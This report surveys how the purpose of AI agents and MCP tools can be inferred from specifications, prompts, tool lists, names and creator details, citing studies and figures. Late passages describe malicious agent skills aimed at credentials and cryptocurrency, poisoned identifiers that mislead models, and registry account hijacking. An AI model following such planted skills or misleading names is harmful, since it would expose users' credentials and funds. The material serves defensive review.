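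A verifier can accept a specification that doesn't constrain what the program does. Of the 14,934 verified specifications that Misu and colleagues examined in their main comparison, 22.7% had no postcondition. Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates and deletes what the verifier disproves, passed the verifier on 94% of the programs in one benchmark, but nearly all of its specifications were useless because they applied only under conditions that no valid input could meet. For example, a verifier would accept any requirement that applied only to memberships both longer than ten years and shorter than five.

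Even a perfect score on both standards would not establish what a program was meant to do. An exact description of the faulty discount function, including the limit of 60%, is consistent with the code and would reject every mutant that gives a different discount. Le-Cong and colleagues avoid this problem by using only programs they believe to be correct, but someone checking whether a program does what its builder wanted can't assume it is correct.

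### One real bug in eight

Real bugs offer a better test because the corrected code shows what the developers wanted. The Defects4J collection contains hundreds of bugs from Java projects, each with the code before and after the fix. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) cites the finding that postconditions written by language models caught about one in eight of these bugs as evidence that models can produce specifications with real semantic understanding.

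The figure comes from *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023), a study that Lahiri co-wrote and that used 525 of the bugs. The researchers gave GPT-4 and the smaller model StarChat the comments describing each faulty function and some surrounding code. One version of the prompt also included the faulty function itself. A postcondition caught a bug if it passed every test on the corrected code and failed at least one on the faulty code. One comment gave the maximum number of characters per line, and GPT-4 turned it into a check that found lines that were too long. The same approach could catch the discount bug, since "up to half price" translates into "at most 50".

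Together, the models caught 64 bugs (12.2%) after ten attempts per function with each model and each prompt. GPT-4 caught 47 with the faulty code in the prompt and 35 without it. These results would be hard to match in practice because the researchers already knew which functions contained the bugs and used the corrected code to filter out bad postconditions. At best, 39% of GPT-4's individual postconditions held on the corrected code, so a developer without that code would have to sort through many false alarms.

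The researchers also ran Daikon on the faulty versions of 101 bugs that either the language models or a rival tool had caught. It produced postconditions for 78 of them, but only three distinguished the faulty code from the fixed code, and two of those were incorrect. The choice of bugs favoured the other methods, but the result is still what one would expect from a tool that infers its rules from the faulty code.

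Newer models do better on the same collection, Defects4J. *SpecProbe* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) gave models a format that could also record values from before the function ran. GPT-5.5 caught 233 of 726 bugs (32%), against 12% for the older GPT-4o. On 29 more recent bugs, each model caught four (14%). With so few bugs, the true rate for GPT-5.5 could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. But the 14% is probably a better guide to unfamiliar code than the 32%, because Defects4J has been public for years and GPT-5.5 may have learnt some of its fixes in training.

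### Verified specifications that copy the bug

The strongest evidence on whether verified specifications match intent comes from programs known to be wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 human-written C programs from programming contests, 903 of them incorrect. They gave three models the written requirement and the code, without saying whether the code was correct, and asked for a formal specification of the required behaviour. An incorrect program should fail verification against a faithful specification. The researchers then ran test cases to find out why each specification had passed or failed.

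| Result for the 903 wrong programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the requirement, and failed as it should | 235 (26%) | 222 (25%) | 219 (24%) |
| Passed because it copied the bug | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Passed because it was too weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the wrong programs. Most of the other attempts either contained syntax errors or failed verification for the wrong reason. Relatively few passed, but those are the dangerous ones because they certify a faulty program as correct. They more often copied the bug than were too vague to catch it, even though the requirement was in the prompt. In the discount example, a model that copied the bug would read "up to half price" in the prompt but write "at most 60" because the program uses 60.

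A related problem arose with correct programs. The verifier proved 22.7% of the specifications that models wrote from the code alone, but only 18.5% of those they wrote from the code and the requirement. In one case, the requirement defined each layer of a shape from the previous one, while the code used a direct formula for the shape's size. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula and its specification passed verification at once, but given both, it followed the requirement and wrote a definition that the verifier could not prove. Anyone who selects specifications by whether they pass verification will therefore tend to select copies of the code.

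The quarter may be an underestimate. The researchers could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, and some of those may be faithful. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which had let DeepSeek-R1 find so many bugs in the earlier experiment. One procedure first worked out the requirement without the code, then revised the specification over several rounds. It raised the faithful share from 25% to 29% overall, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the revision rounds than without them.

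Judging programs in ordinary language, with an existing method called HoarePrompt, worked much better. In this method, a model describes what is true at each point in the program and then decides whether the program meets the requirement. On 557 of the programs, GPT-5.5 with HoarePrompt accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the wrong ones. So the models could often tell that the code and the requirement disagreed, but they were much worse at turning the requirement into a formal statement that a verifier could use.

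### From code to system prompts

A system prompt is closer to a specification than to code because it describes what the agent should do. A reader therefore has evidence of intent that Daikon does not use, and HoarePrompt's results suggest that a language model can compare such text with other evidence without a formal language. However, the contest problems used to test HoarePrompt state their requirements in far more detail than most prompts do, and builders often leave requirements out altogether.

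Code has a precise meaning that prompts lack. The rules of Python fix the meaning of `min(5 * years, 60)`, so it always returns 60 when `years` is 15. No such rules fix the meaning of "Answer customers' questions about the status of their orders". One model may treat a request to refund the delivery charge on a late parcel as part of that job, and another may refuse it. Even simple technical instructions can be ambiguous. Lahiri gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which could mean keeping one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or removing every number that repeats (1, 3, 4).

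An automatic verifier also can't check a requirement written in ordinary language. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, describe a faulty program that merges overlapping intervals, with a note that the intervals "should be sorted before merging". The program does sort them, but by where they end instead of where they start. An automatic check can catch this error only if someone first rewrites the note as a precise condition on the starting points. A company could write such conditions for some parts of an agent's job, such as a maximum refund, but would struggle to write one for an instruction to be "friendly".

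A prompt is also part of the agent's implementation. The discount bug is visible because the description and the code disagree. If Dana wrote "offer members up to 60% off" in a prompt when she meant 50%, the agent would offer 60%, and anyone who read the prompt would infer 60%. Readers would have no other statement of the rule to check it against, unless she had also written the correct limit in the agent's description or somebody had built it into a tool.

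Comparing artifacts with each other does carry over from programs to agents. As with the Linux driver, the mismatch between Order Helper's prompt and its billing tool suggests that something is wrong without showing what. Pattern mining could work too. If 199 of a company's 200 order-status agents can't change billing records, the one that can is worth checking. But if the 199 are copies of one template, they reflect a single decision, and the pattern is much weaker evidence than the count suggests.

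In Lahiri's view, only the user can say whether a specification is right, so the practical problem is how to ask. The review describes TiCoder, which generates several versions of a program from one request, finds inputs for which they give different results, and asks the user which result is correct. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The same approach would suit Order Helper. To get the missing rule, a reviewer could ask Dana about a specific case rather than ask her to describe the agent's purpose. For example, the billing tool makes refunds possible, so the reviewer could ask whether the agent should refund the delivery charge if a parcel arrives three days late and the customer wants that money back.

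## How well can classifiers sort agents and tools by purpose?

A reviewer can ask Dana a question like that, but can't ask the builders of 200,000 agents. Companies and researchers with long lists of agents or tools use classifiers, which are programs that assign each text a label. Most research on labelling purposes has used the short requests that people make to chatbots and voice assistants, which are a simpler kind of text.

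### Requests that fit no label

Intent classification is the task of assigning a text to one of a fixed set of purposes or requests. For Order Helper's customers, the labels might be "track an order", "return an item" and "change an address". The classifier reads a request and gives each label a score, and the highest score wins. These scores are invented:

| Request | Track an order | Return an item | Change an address |
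|---|---|---|---|
| "Where's my parcel?" | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| "Write my son's essay on volcanoes" | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

None of the labels fit the essay, but "track an order" still gets the highest score. A rejection rule can prevent this mistake, for example one that returns "none of these" whenever the top score is below 0.7.

Most early datasets contained only requests that fitted some label, so researchers could not use them to measure how well rules for detecting other requests worked. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset, now known as CLINC150, that includes both kinds. It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, from banking to cooking, and 1,200 out-of-scope requests that match none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing".

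One study tested three ways of rejecting out-of-scope requests, meaning those that fit none of the classifier's labels: training the classifier on an extra "none" label, setting a minimum score, and using a separate classifier to decide whether a request was in scope. BERT, a language model from 2018, chose the right intent for 96.9% of in-scope requests, but it recognised only 40.3% of out-of-scope requests with the extra label and 52.3% with a minimum score. The best system recognised 66%, so every system wrongly assigned a label to at least a third of the out-of-scope requests.

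Language models have since narrowed this gap, though with drawbacks. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on labelled examples and compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model that received only the list of labels.

| Result on CLINC150 | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope requests labelled correctly | 96.0% | 89.2% |
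| Out-of-scope requests recognised | 58.1% | 85.6% |

Claude was also more likely to reject a request that fit a label. The published recall and F1 scores imply that about 98% of RoBERTa's rejections were correct, compared with 84% of Claude's. Haiku 4.5 is no longer a current model, and larger models may do better on both measures.

Rodrigues and Vas also divided the 150 intents between two imaginary apps. RoBERTa, trained on the first app's labels, scored 96.8% on that app and 0% on the other, because it could only produce labels from its training data. Claude scored about 94% on each app when given that app's list of labels. This flexibility matters for an inventory of agents because its categories change as people build new kinds.

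But longer lists of labels make it harder to reject requests that fit none of them. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), shortening the list raised two language models' overall accuracy by 8% to 12%. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a system that shortens the list automatically. A fast classifier labels the easy requests and passes the low-confidence ones to a language model, which chooses among the few most likely labels and "out of scope".

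### Why a configuration is harder to label

A customer who asks where a parcel is has one intent, but an agent's configuration may have to support many jobs for months. Even if Order Helper's prompt mentioned both order questions and refunds, a classifier limited to one label would miss one of them. Rodrigues and Vas did not test requests with several intents, so their results don't show how well a model would find every purpose in a longer text.

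One solution is to allow several labels. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026) did so for MCP tools and found that data retrieval and API interaction together accounted for 76.6% of them. But these labels describe how a tool works rather than what people would use it for. For example, a tool that fetches medical records and one that fetches football scores would both get the data retrieval label.

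Other studies make the classifier assign every item to a category. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, prompts a model to invent at most ten categories and sort every server into them as evenly as possible. An even spread may suit a benchmark, but if the same prompt were used on a company's agents, the size of each category would reveal little. An agent with an unusual purpose would also be hidden in the nearest category.

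Many tools have unusual purposes. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) sorted MCP tools into 58,915 narrow capabilities, nearly a quarter of which contained a single tool. One example was managing a pronunciation dictionary, which a short list of business functions is unlikely to include.

Some agents are not specific to any field. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) has a separate label for "general-purpose hosts", which are usually chatbots that users connect to whatever servers they need. According to the paper, the available files are sometimes not enough to classify an application.

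A single "none of these" answer would therefore hide several different situations:

| Configuration | Why no single label scores highly | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers order questions and issues refunds | Two labels fit | Both labels |
| Maintains a pronunciation dictionary | No label fits | "Not on the list" |
| Chatbot to which users add their own tools | The agent has no particular field | "General-purpose" |
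| "You are a helpful assistant." | The text says too little | "Cannot tell" |

The solution for the dictionary agent is to add a category, but classifying the helpful assistant would require asking its builder what it is for.

### The GPT Store's categories

OpenAI's GPT Store, which opened in January 2024, was an early attempt to sort a large public collection of assistants. It lists GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build. In *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) examined its categories and those of three independent stores in March 2024.

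OpenAI had seven named categories for GPTs, including Writing, Programming and Lifestyle, plus "Other". Su and colleagues criticised the categories, which left out finance, travel and health. One category was called "DALL·E", after OpenAI's image generator, so users had to know the tool's name to find GPTs for making pictures.

Stores with more categories had other problems. GPTStore.AI had 48, some of which overlapped, so a GPT that planned workouts could have gone under "Fitness Coaching" or "Health & Wellness". GPTs App, the largest of the independent stores, had 27. Su and colleagues considered 27 a good compromise, but only 225,617 of the store's roughly 798,000 GPTs (about 28%) had a category. They suggest that new GPTs were arriving faster than the site could classify them.

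Su and colleagues judged how the categories looked to a visitor. Their study is good evidence that store categories were incomplete and poorly chosen. It doesn't show how accurate the existing labels were, because they did not measure how many GPTs were in the right category or how accurately any automatic classifier had placed them.

Labels were missing on more than one site. *GPTs Window Shopping* (2024) found no reported category for 45.6% of the GPTs in its data, and *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) still recorded "Other" and "None" among OpenAI's categories. *Agent Skills* (2026) found marketplace tags for agent skills so sparse and inconsistent that it used a language model to choose a category from each skill's name and description.

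### How Stein classified 177,436 tools

The UK AI Security Institute's study of MCP tools is one of the largest attempts to label tools by the work they support. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidate servers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed those that were not MCP servers or did not clearly define their tools, which left 19,388. The model then extracted the tools from each server's README and labelled each tool in two ways.

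One label recorded the tool's direct impact as perception, reasoning or action. Perception tools, such as `get_order`, read data. Reasoning tools analyse or plan, for example by running a calculation. Action tools, such as `send_email`, change something outside the agent. The model could answer "None" if the impact was unclear.

The other label came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Its 18,796 tasks would not fit into one prompt, so the model narrowed them down in steps. For `get_order`, the steps might go like this:

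1. The model chooses one of 12 broad categories, here "Business management, finance, and customer service operations".
2. It chooses one of the roughly 33 clusters in that category, here "Customer service and client relationship management".
3. It chooses one of the roughly 47 tasks in that cluster, here "Respond to customer inquiries and complaints".

This reduces 18,796 options to about 92, but a mistake at the first step makes the correct task unreachable. If the model were right 90% of the time at each step, it would reach the correct task 73% of the time (0.9³). The model was also told to pick the single best answer at each step, with no "none" option.

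The model received the server's name, description and README summary along with each tool. This context helps it classify a tool called `search`, which could search almost anything. But it also makes the model more likely to give all of a server's tools the same label. Stein found that 84% of servers had tools from only one category, and some of that consistency may come from the shared context.

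### How far people agreed with the labels

Stein recruited 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning. Six labelled 100 servers each and eight labelled 100 tools each, without seeing the model's answers. The table also gives Fleiss' kappa, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement, but works for more than two people. The paper describes it as a measure of agreement among the human labellers.

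| Label | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Broad O*NET category, for tools | 74% | 0.57 |
| Broad O*NET category, for servers | 78% | 0.32 |
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Narrow or general purpose | 72% | 0.3 |
| How independently a server can make payments | 83% | 0.42 |

The division into perception, reasoning and action is the most reliable of these. The O*NET figures are weaker than they look because one category is so common. The validators agreed with the model 74% of the time, but the model put 67% of all tools in the information technology category, so a person who gave every tool that label would agree with it about 67% of the time.

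Agreement was worse at the finer levels. Even two language models, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, agreed less than 70% of the time, so Stein mainly reports the 12 broad categories. At that level, looking up an order and changing a bill both belong to "Business management, finance, and customer service operations", so the labels with better agreement are too broad to separate Order Helper's two tasks.

Other studies report higher figures, but they used an easier test. In *SkillRet* (2026), experts judged whether a model's labels for 200 agent skills were appropriate, and accepted 95.5% of the broad categories and 92.2% of the sub-categories. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* reports 94% for 50 MCP tools that its researchers inspected. Since people tend to accept a label that is already there, these classifiers are not necessarily better than Stein's.

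### What Stein found

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of published tools, followed by business, finance and customer service at 18% and scientific research at 5%. Servers in the IT category received 90% of downloads.

About half of the published tools only read data, and 36% were action tools. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the study's 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies. Much of the growth came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer.

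Downloads are only a rough guide to use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download records, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. The records leave out servers that run remotely and copies that a company has already stored, and Stein warns that they may mostly show what developers are trying out. On NPM, one of the study's two package registries, 13 servers received 79% of downloads, so mislabelling a few popular servers could noticeably change the trend.

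Stein also used the occupations to estimate how much harm a tool could do. O*NET surveys workers about how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. Most action tools belonged to occupations with medium scores, although high-stakes financial occupations had more tools than the general pattern predicted. The number of servers with payment functions grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But an occupation's score can be misleading for a single tool. The medical tools in the study, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

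The share of servers written with AI is relevant to the quality of the text that classifiers read. To find signs of AI use, Stein searched each project for credits that coding agents add to their changes, files such as CLAUDE.md, contributions from known AI accounts, and mentions of AI tools by name. In 28% of servers, which held 36% of the tools, some of this evidence dated from the project's first month. Even the 62% recorded for new servers in February 2026 is probably an underestimate, because many uses of AI leave no trace. In a check of 197 projects, Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, classified 85 of the READMEs as AI-generated. Stein's method had flagged only 24 of those 85 projects.

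It seems likely that Sonnet 4.5 was often labelling text written by another language model, although detectors of AI-written text make mistakes too. An AI system can use the code to write a README that describes what each tool does, even without information about why the developer wanted the tool.

Stein's study measures what tools enable agents to do, not why anyone deployed them. If a shop and a fraudster download the same email server, the study counts each download the same way, as a download of an action tool. It also excludes unpublished tools that companies build for themselves, which probably include many that give internal agents their specific purpose.

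### The same tools under other labels

Tang and colleagues found a very different share for software. They collected 1,328,233 tools from 17 marketplaces, extracting them from source code instead of READMEs, and classified only 15% as software development. They conclude that MCP has "outgrown" that field.

The two samples differ in date and source, but their different lists of labels probably explain much of the gap. Stein's IT category covers the design, implementation and maintenance of systems of every kind. Tang and colleagues used 18 broad domains, including separate ones for infrastructure, data, security, the web and artificial intelligence. A tool that restarts a server would count as IT for Stein and could count as infrastructure for Tang and colleagues. Anyone quoting either percentage should also give the other labels.

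Their method can reject every category when none fits, an option that Stein's O*NET labels lacked. Software converts each category, and each tool's description and function signature, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It assigns a tool to a category automatically if that category's embedding is close enough to the tool's and clearly closer than the next. Otherwise, a language model is used to pick a category or reject them all. The researchers found that embeddings distinguish topics better than operations. For example, `create_issue` and `delete_issue` have similar embeddings because both concern issues, the reports that programmers use to track problems. For a security team, the difference between creating and deleting may matter more than the topic.

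A language model judged that 87% of a sample of 200 tools were in the correct narrow category, and its judgments closely matched those of two of the researchers. That is impressive given 58,915 possible categories, but the figure excludes tools that were never assigned one. The researchers removed about a fifth of the original tools at the start because they had no readable description or signature. Others fitted no category. In the end, 953,172 tools, or 72% of those extracted, received a narrow label. Poorly documented tools are the ones whose purpose is hardest to infer, so the 87% figure is weak evidence of how well a classifier would do on them.

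### Narrow and general tools

How much a tool reveals about an agent's purpose depends on how many purposes it could serve. Consider two invented agents with no system prompt or description to help the reader:

| Agent | Tools |
|---|---|
| A | `get_order`, `check_return_window`, `issue_refund` |
| B | `read_file`, `fetch_url`, `run_shell` |

Agent A almost certainly handles returns for a shop. Agent B can read files, download web pages and run any command on a computer. It could be fixing software, resizing photographs, preparing monthly accounts or copying customer data to a stranger's server. With the right credentials, it could also issue refunds by sending commands to the payment system.

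Some invented figures show how much each tool narrows the possibilities. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, divided equally among four purposes:

| Purpose | All agents | Agents with `issue_refund` | Agents with `run_shell` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 250 | 57 | 20 |
| Software development | 250 | 1 | 80 |
| Data analysis | 250 | 1 | 50 |
| IT operations | 250 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 200 |

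A reader who knows nothing about an agent's tools has a 25% chance of guessing its purpose. If the agent has `issue_refund`, guessing "customer support" is right for 57 of 60 agents (95%). If it has `run_shell`, the best guess is "software development", which is right for only 80 of 200 (40%). Having `run_shell` doesn't make any purpose very unlikely, since even customer support accounts for one in ten of the agents that have it. Agents whose only tool is `run_shell` look identical whatever their purpose, which lowers the maximum accuracy any reader can reach.

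Even from a narrow tool, you can tell only what kind of work an agent does, not the motive behind it. An agent that refunds customers and one that sends refunds to its builder's accomplices might both have an `issue_refund` tool.

A tool with a narrow name can also be general. If `issue_refund` accepts only an order number and returns the price that the customer paid, it can do little else. If it accepts any amount and any bank account, it is a payment tool. The reader has to check the input schema to tell which, as with Order Helper's billing tool. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) describes an extreme case, the "God Tool", which has a name like `do_anything` and inputs for an unspecified action and its parameters. Its manifest entry contains almost no evidence of purpose.

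When a classifier must choose a label, its output doesn't show this lack of evidence. The 12 broad categories in Stein's study don't include one for tools that could serve any occupation. `run_shell` looks most like IT work, so the model would probably label it IT even if an accountant's agent used it to reconcile invoices. Some of the 90% of downloads in the IT category may therefore support other kinds of work.

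Stein separately recorded whether each server gave access to a narrow environment, such as one company's software, or a general one, such as the open web. The validators often disagreed about this label (kappa of 0.3). The prompt also included an example of a server with almost no documentation and labelled it general-purpose, which may have led the model to label other poorly documented servers general-purpose too.

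With those reservations in mind, general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the 16 months. They made up only 14% of published tools, so counts of published tools are a misleading guide to what people install. Stein expects tool lists to become less informative about where agents are working if this trend continues. Stein suggests also monitoring skills and AGENTS.md files, because they describe specific jobs that agents do with general tools. An agent with `run_shell` and a skill for reconciling invoices is much easier to classify than one with `run_shell` alone.

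## How much do an agent's name and its creator's details add?

If an agent named Invoice Reconciler had `run_shell` and no skills, most people would still guess that it reconciles invoices. A name can settle an agent's purpose when its tools are too general to do so. But builders can choose almost any name, so a reader needs to know how much weight it deserves. Studies of program code provide good controlled evidence on this, because researchers can change every name in a program without changing what it does.

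### Renaming a program

Here are three versions of the shop's discount function, without its description:

```python
def discount(years):
    return min(5 * years, 60)

def f1(v1):
    return min(5 * v1, 60)

def packing_minutes(parcels):
    return min(5 * parcels, 60)
```

All three return the same number for the same input. The first looks like a discount that grows with time. The second multiplies a number by five and caps the result at 60, for no obvious reason. The third seems to estimate how long it takes to pack parcels, up to an hour.

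In experiments of this kind, researchers replace a name everywhere it occurs. They usually keep names that refer to code outside the excerpt, since changing them could break the program. If a model's answers then change in a consistent direction, the names are the likely cause.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked four models to summarise programs with and without their descriptive names. When GPT-4o saw a Minesweeper program with its original names, it recognised the game and explained how a player wins. Without them, it described the code line by line as updates to a grid and never mentioned a game.

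The researchers used two kinds of code: Python classes (bundles of related data and functions) written for practical tasks, and solutions to programming contests. The scores are out of 100:

| Model | Practical classes, original names | Practical classes, names removed | Contest code, original names | Contest code, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
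| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

Names mattered less in contest code. Its variable names had a median length of about two characters, compared with eight in the practical classes, and its algorithms are often recognisable from their structure. GPT-4o graded all the summaries, including its own, so the exact scores deserve some caution. But a bias towards its own writing would raise its scores both with and without names, so it is unlikely to explain the fall.

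Names also affected how well GPT-4o predicted a program's output, although they should be irrelevant to that task. On contest code, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 68.7% when strings of near-identical characters replaced the names. Memory may be part of the reason. When the researchers changed the inputs, GPT-4o sometimes gave the answer for the old input. It did this 13 times with the original names, five times with the near-identical strings and twice with misleading names. Familiar names seem to help a model recall programs it has seen before. If the same happens with agents, a model that reads the name "Travel Planner" might assume that booking hotels is part of the agent's purpose because other travel planners do it.

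### Wrong names are worse than none

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a program's names suggest the wrong purpose. They took names from one program and put them into an unrelated one. They then gave a model the altered code and a description of each program, and asked it to choose the description that fitted the code.

| Model | Correct with original names | Correct with placeholders | Correct with misleading names |
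|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the models did about as well with placeholders such as `func0` and `var1` as with the original names, so they could work out the answer from the code. Misleading names still lowered their scores by 20 to 25 percentage points, and GPT-3.5-turbo did little better than a coin toss. Shen and colleagues call this reliance on names "lexical superstition".

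The researchers also tried to reduce the effect of misleading names. They told some models that the names might be wrong and instructed them to substitute placeholders before answering, or showed them examples of renamed code with correct answers. They trained smaller models further on code with placeholders. These measures narrowed the gap between results on code with original names and code with misleading names, but none closed it, and the models trained only on placeholders got worse at summarising ordinary code.

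In another test, the researchers replaced one name at a time. Replacing a function's name lowered summary quality more than replacing the name of an input or a variable, even though the function's name usually appeared only once. An agent's name is similar, since it stands for the whole agent and appears at the top of every listing.

Names mattered much less when a variable's type, such as a number or a list, was clear from how the program used it. Renaming 317 such variables changed the models' accuracy by at most about three percentage points, sometimes raising it, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

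This suggests that an agent's name adds most when a reader has little else to check it against. If someone renamed Order Helper "Invoice Auditor", its prompt would still mention order status, and a careful reader could overrule the name. But if an agent has only a `run_shell` tool and the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the name is almost the only evidence of its purpose.

### Asking a model to check the names

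In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested whether a model would correct wrong names if asked to. The main test program draws a diagram whose points push each other apart. Guzmán Lorenzo changed `repulsion` to `attraction` and `damping` to `amplification`, ran the program through software that makes code hard to read, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to make it readable again.

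The request had four versions, each used three times. Three versions told the model to verify the names, and one of these also warned that somebody might have chosen them to deceive. The model kept both wrong names in all 12 runs. In 15 of 17 runs, it kept a wrong name in the code even though it correctly described the operation in a comment, for example by putting "repulsion force strength" next to `attraction`.

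Guzmán Lorenzo got better results by asking for a fresh implementation instead of a readable version of the old one. The name `attraction` remained in one run out of five, and `amplification` in none. The fresh versions of a second program, which finds routes, had no wrong names.

The model was arguably right to keep the names, because someone who asks for a readable version of a program may want the original author's words, however odd, and the recovered names are the closest thing to them. This argument is weaker for the requests that included an instruction to check each name against the mathematics.

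The study covers only two programs and mostly one model, and its sole author scored the comments knowing which names were wrong. In single exploratory runs on code that wasn't scrambled, the model did correct wrong names. Most agent configurations are also readable, so they may be closer to that easier case.

Still, the fresh-start request suggests a simple test for an inventory. A reviewer could remove an agent's name, ask a model to describe the agent's purpose from everything else, and compare the description with the name. For Order Helper, the description would roughly match the name. For the agent with only `run_shell`, the model should answer "cannot tell", which would show that only the name had indicated the agent's purpose.

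Code is only an analogue of an agent's configuration. Names may matter less in a configuration, because a system prompt often states a purpose in plain words. But they may matter more because the reader can't see the operations behind a name like `update_billing_record`, which are on a server, whereas a program contains the operations that its names describe. The models in these three studies are also no longer current, and newer ones may rely on names less.

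### What the creator's details can support

Creator metadata is evidence about a person or an organisation. A reader has to get from there to the agent, and how far each detail helps varies:

| Detail | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Author: Dana Reyes | There is someone to ask about the billing tool | Whether Dana wrote the prompt herself |
| Organisation: Customer Operations | Support work is more likely than sales | Which of the team's jobs this agent does |
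| Domain: the shop's own | The publisher controlled the domain at the time of the check | Whether the shop approved the agent |
| Verification badge | The platform checked an account, a domain or payment details | Whether the agent does what its description says |

Knowing the creator's department can improve a guess. In the earlier example of 100 agents with identical configurations, it raised the best possible accuracy from 60% to 78%. But the creator's details can't distinguish between agents built by the same person. If Dana also builds an agent that plans her team's shifts and another that summarises complaints, all three will have the same author, organisation and domain.

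An agent's name and its creator's details are more useful for finding related agents once one has turned out to be harmful. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 agent skills from two public registries and confirmed that 157 were malicious, 85 of them from one publisher. That publisher's skills imitated 85 brands in 15 industries, and all of them contained the same 26 lines of text, including an assurance that the user's credentials were safe. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of 703 malicious skills from the ClawHub marketplace, 247 belong to a single cryptocurrency-theft campaign, and 78% of those trace back to one account. In both cases, a reviewer who caught one of these skills could have found dozens more by looking up its publisher.

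A clean record is much weaker evidence, because a new account has no bad history and an attacker whose account attracts suspicion can open another one.

### What verification checks

The official MCP Registry, which is still in preview, ties the first part of a server's name to its publisher. In an example from Model Context Protocol, the publisher of `io.github.alice/weather-server` must log in through GitHub as `alice`. A company can use its web domain instead, so the owner of example.com publishes under `com.example`. The registry checks ownership when someone publishes a server, according to its README on pkg.go.dev.

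This makes it hard for a stranger to publish under Alice's name. But Alice chooses everything after the slash, so the check would still pass if `weather-server` read her users' email.

OpenAI also verifies people who publish GPTs in its store. A builder's profile can include a name, a website on a verified domain and verified social media accounts. For a personal account, verification can involve billing details or proof of owning a domain. For companies and schools, OpenAI says domain verification confirms that the institution controls an email domain. These checks identify who is behind a GPT but don't involve comparing its instructions with its description. OpenAI has separate policy requirements for public GPTs, so a published GPT may have passed other checks.

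Control of an account can also change after the check. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 MCP servers from six registries in mid-2025. Most listings in four of the registries were links to GitHub. Of the 1,379 links that no longer worked, 212 led to accounts their owners had deleted. GitHub lets anyone take over a deleted account's name after 90 days, so a stranger could claim the name, recreate the server and inherit its place in the registry.

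Another 304 listings used GitHub account names that the owners had since changed. GitHub redirects visitors to the new address until someone else claims the old name and recreates the project there. The researchers also found nine GitHub access tokens that server owners had mistakenly pasted into public configuration examples. Five still worked and could have let strangers edit the owners' projects.

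Li and Gao measured opportunities for hijacking but did not report that anyone had used them. Even so, a creator's name in a registry is reliable only as of the last check of who controlled the account. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that when an attacker takes over a trusted project, the harmful version can reach existing users as a routine update.

### Copied names and cloned agents

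Many agents have the same name as another agent, or nearly the same. *LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (Xie, Hou and colleagues, 2024) searched 785,129 apps from six stores, including OpenAI's GPT Store, for squatting and cloning. Squatting was defined as using the same name as an existing app or a slightly altered one, and cloning as copying what an app does. The researchers looked for squatters by generating variations on popular names with 14 rules, such as adding "Pro", inserting an emoji or changing the order of the words, and for clones by comparing descriptions and instructions.

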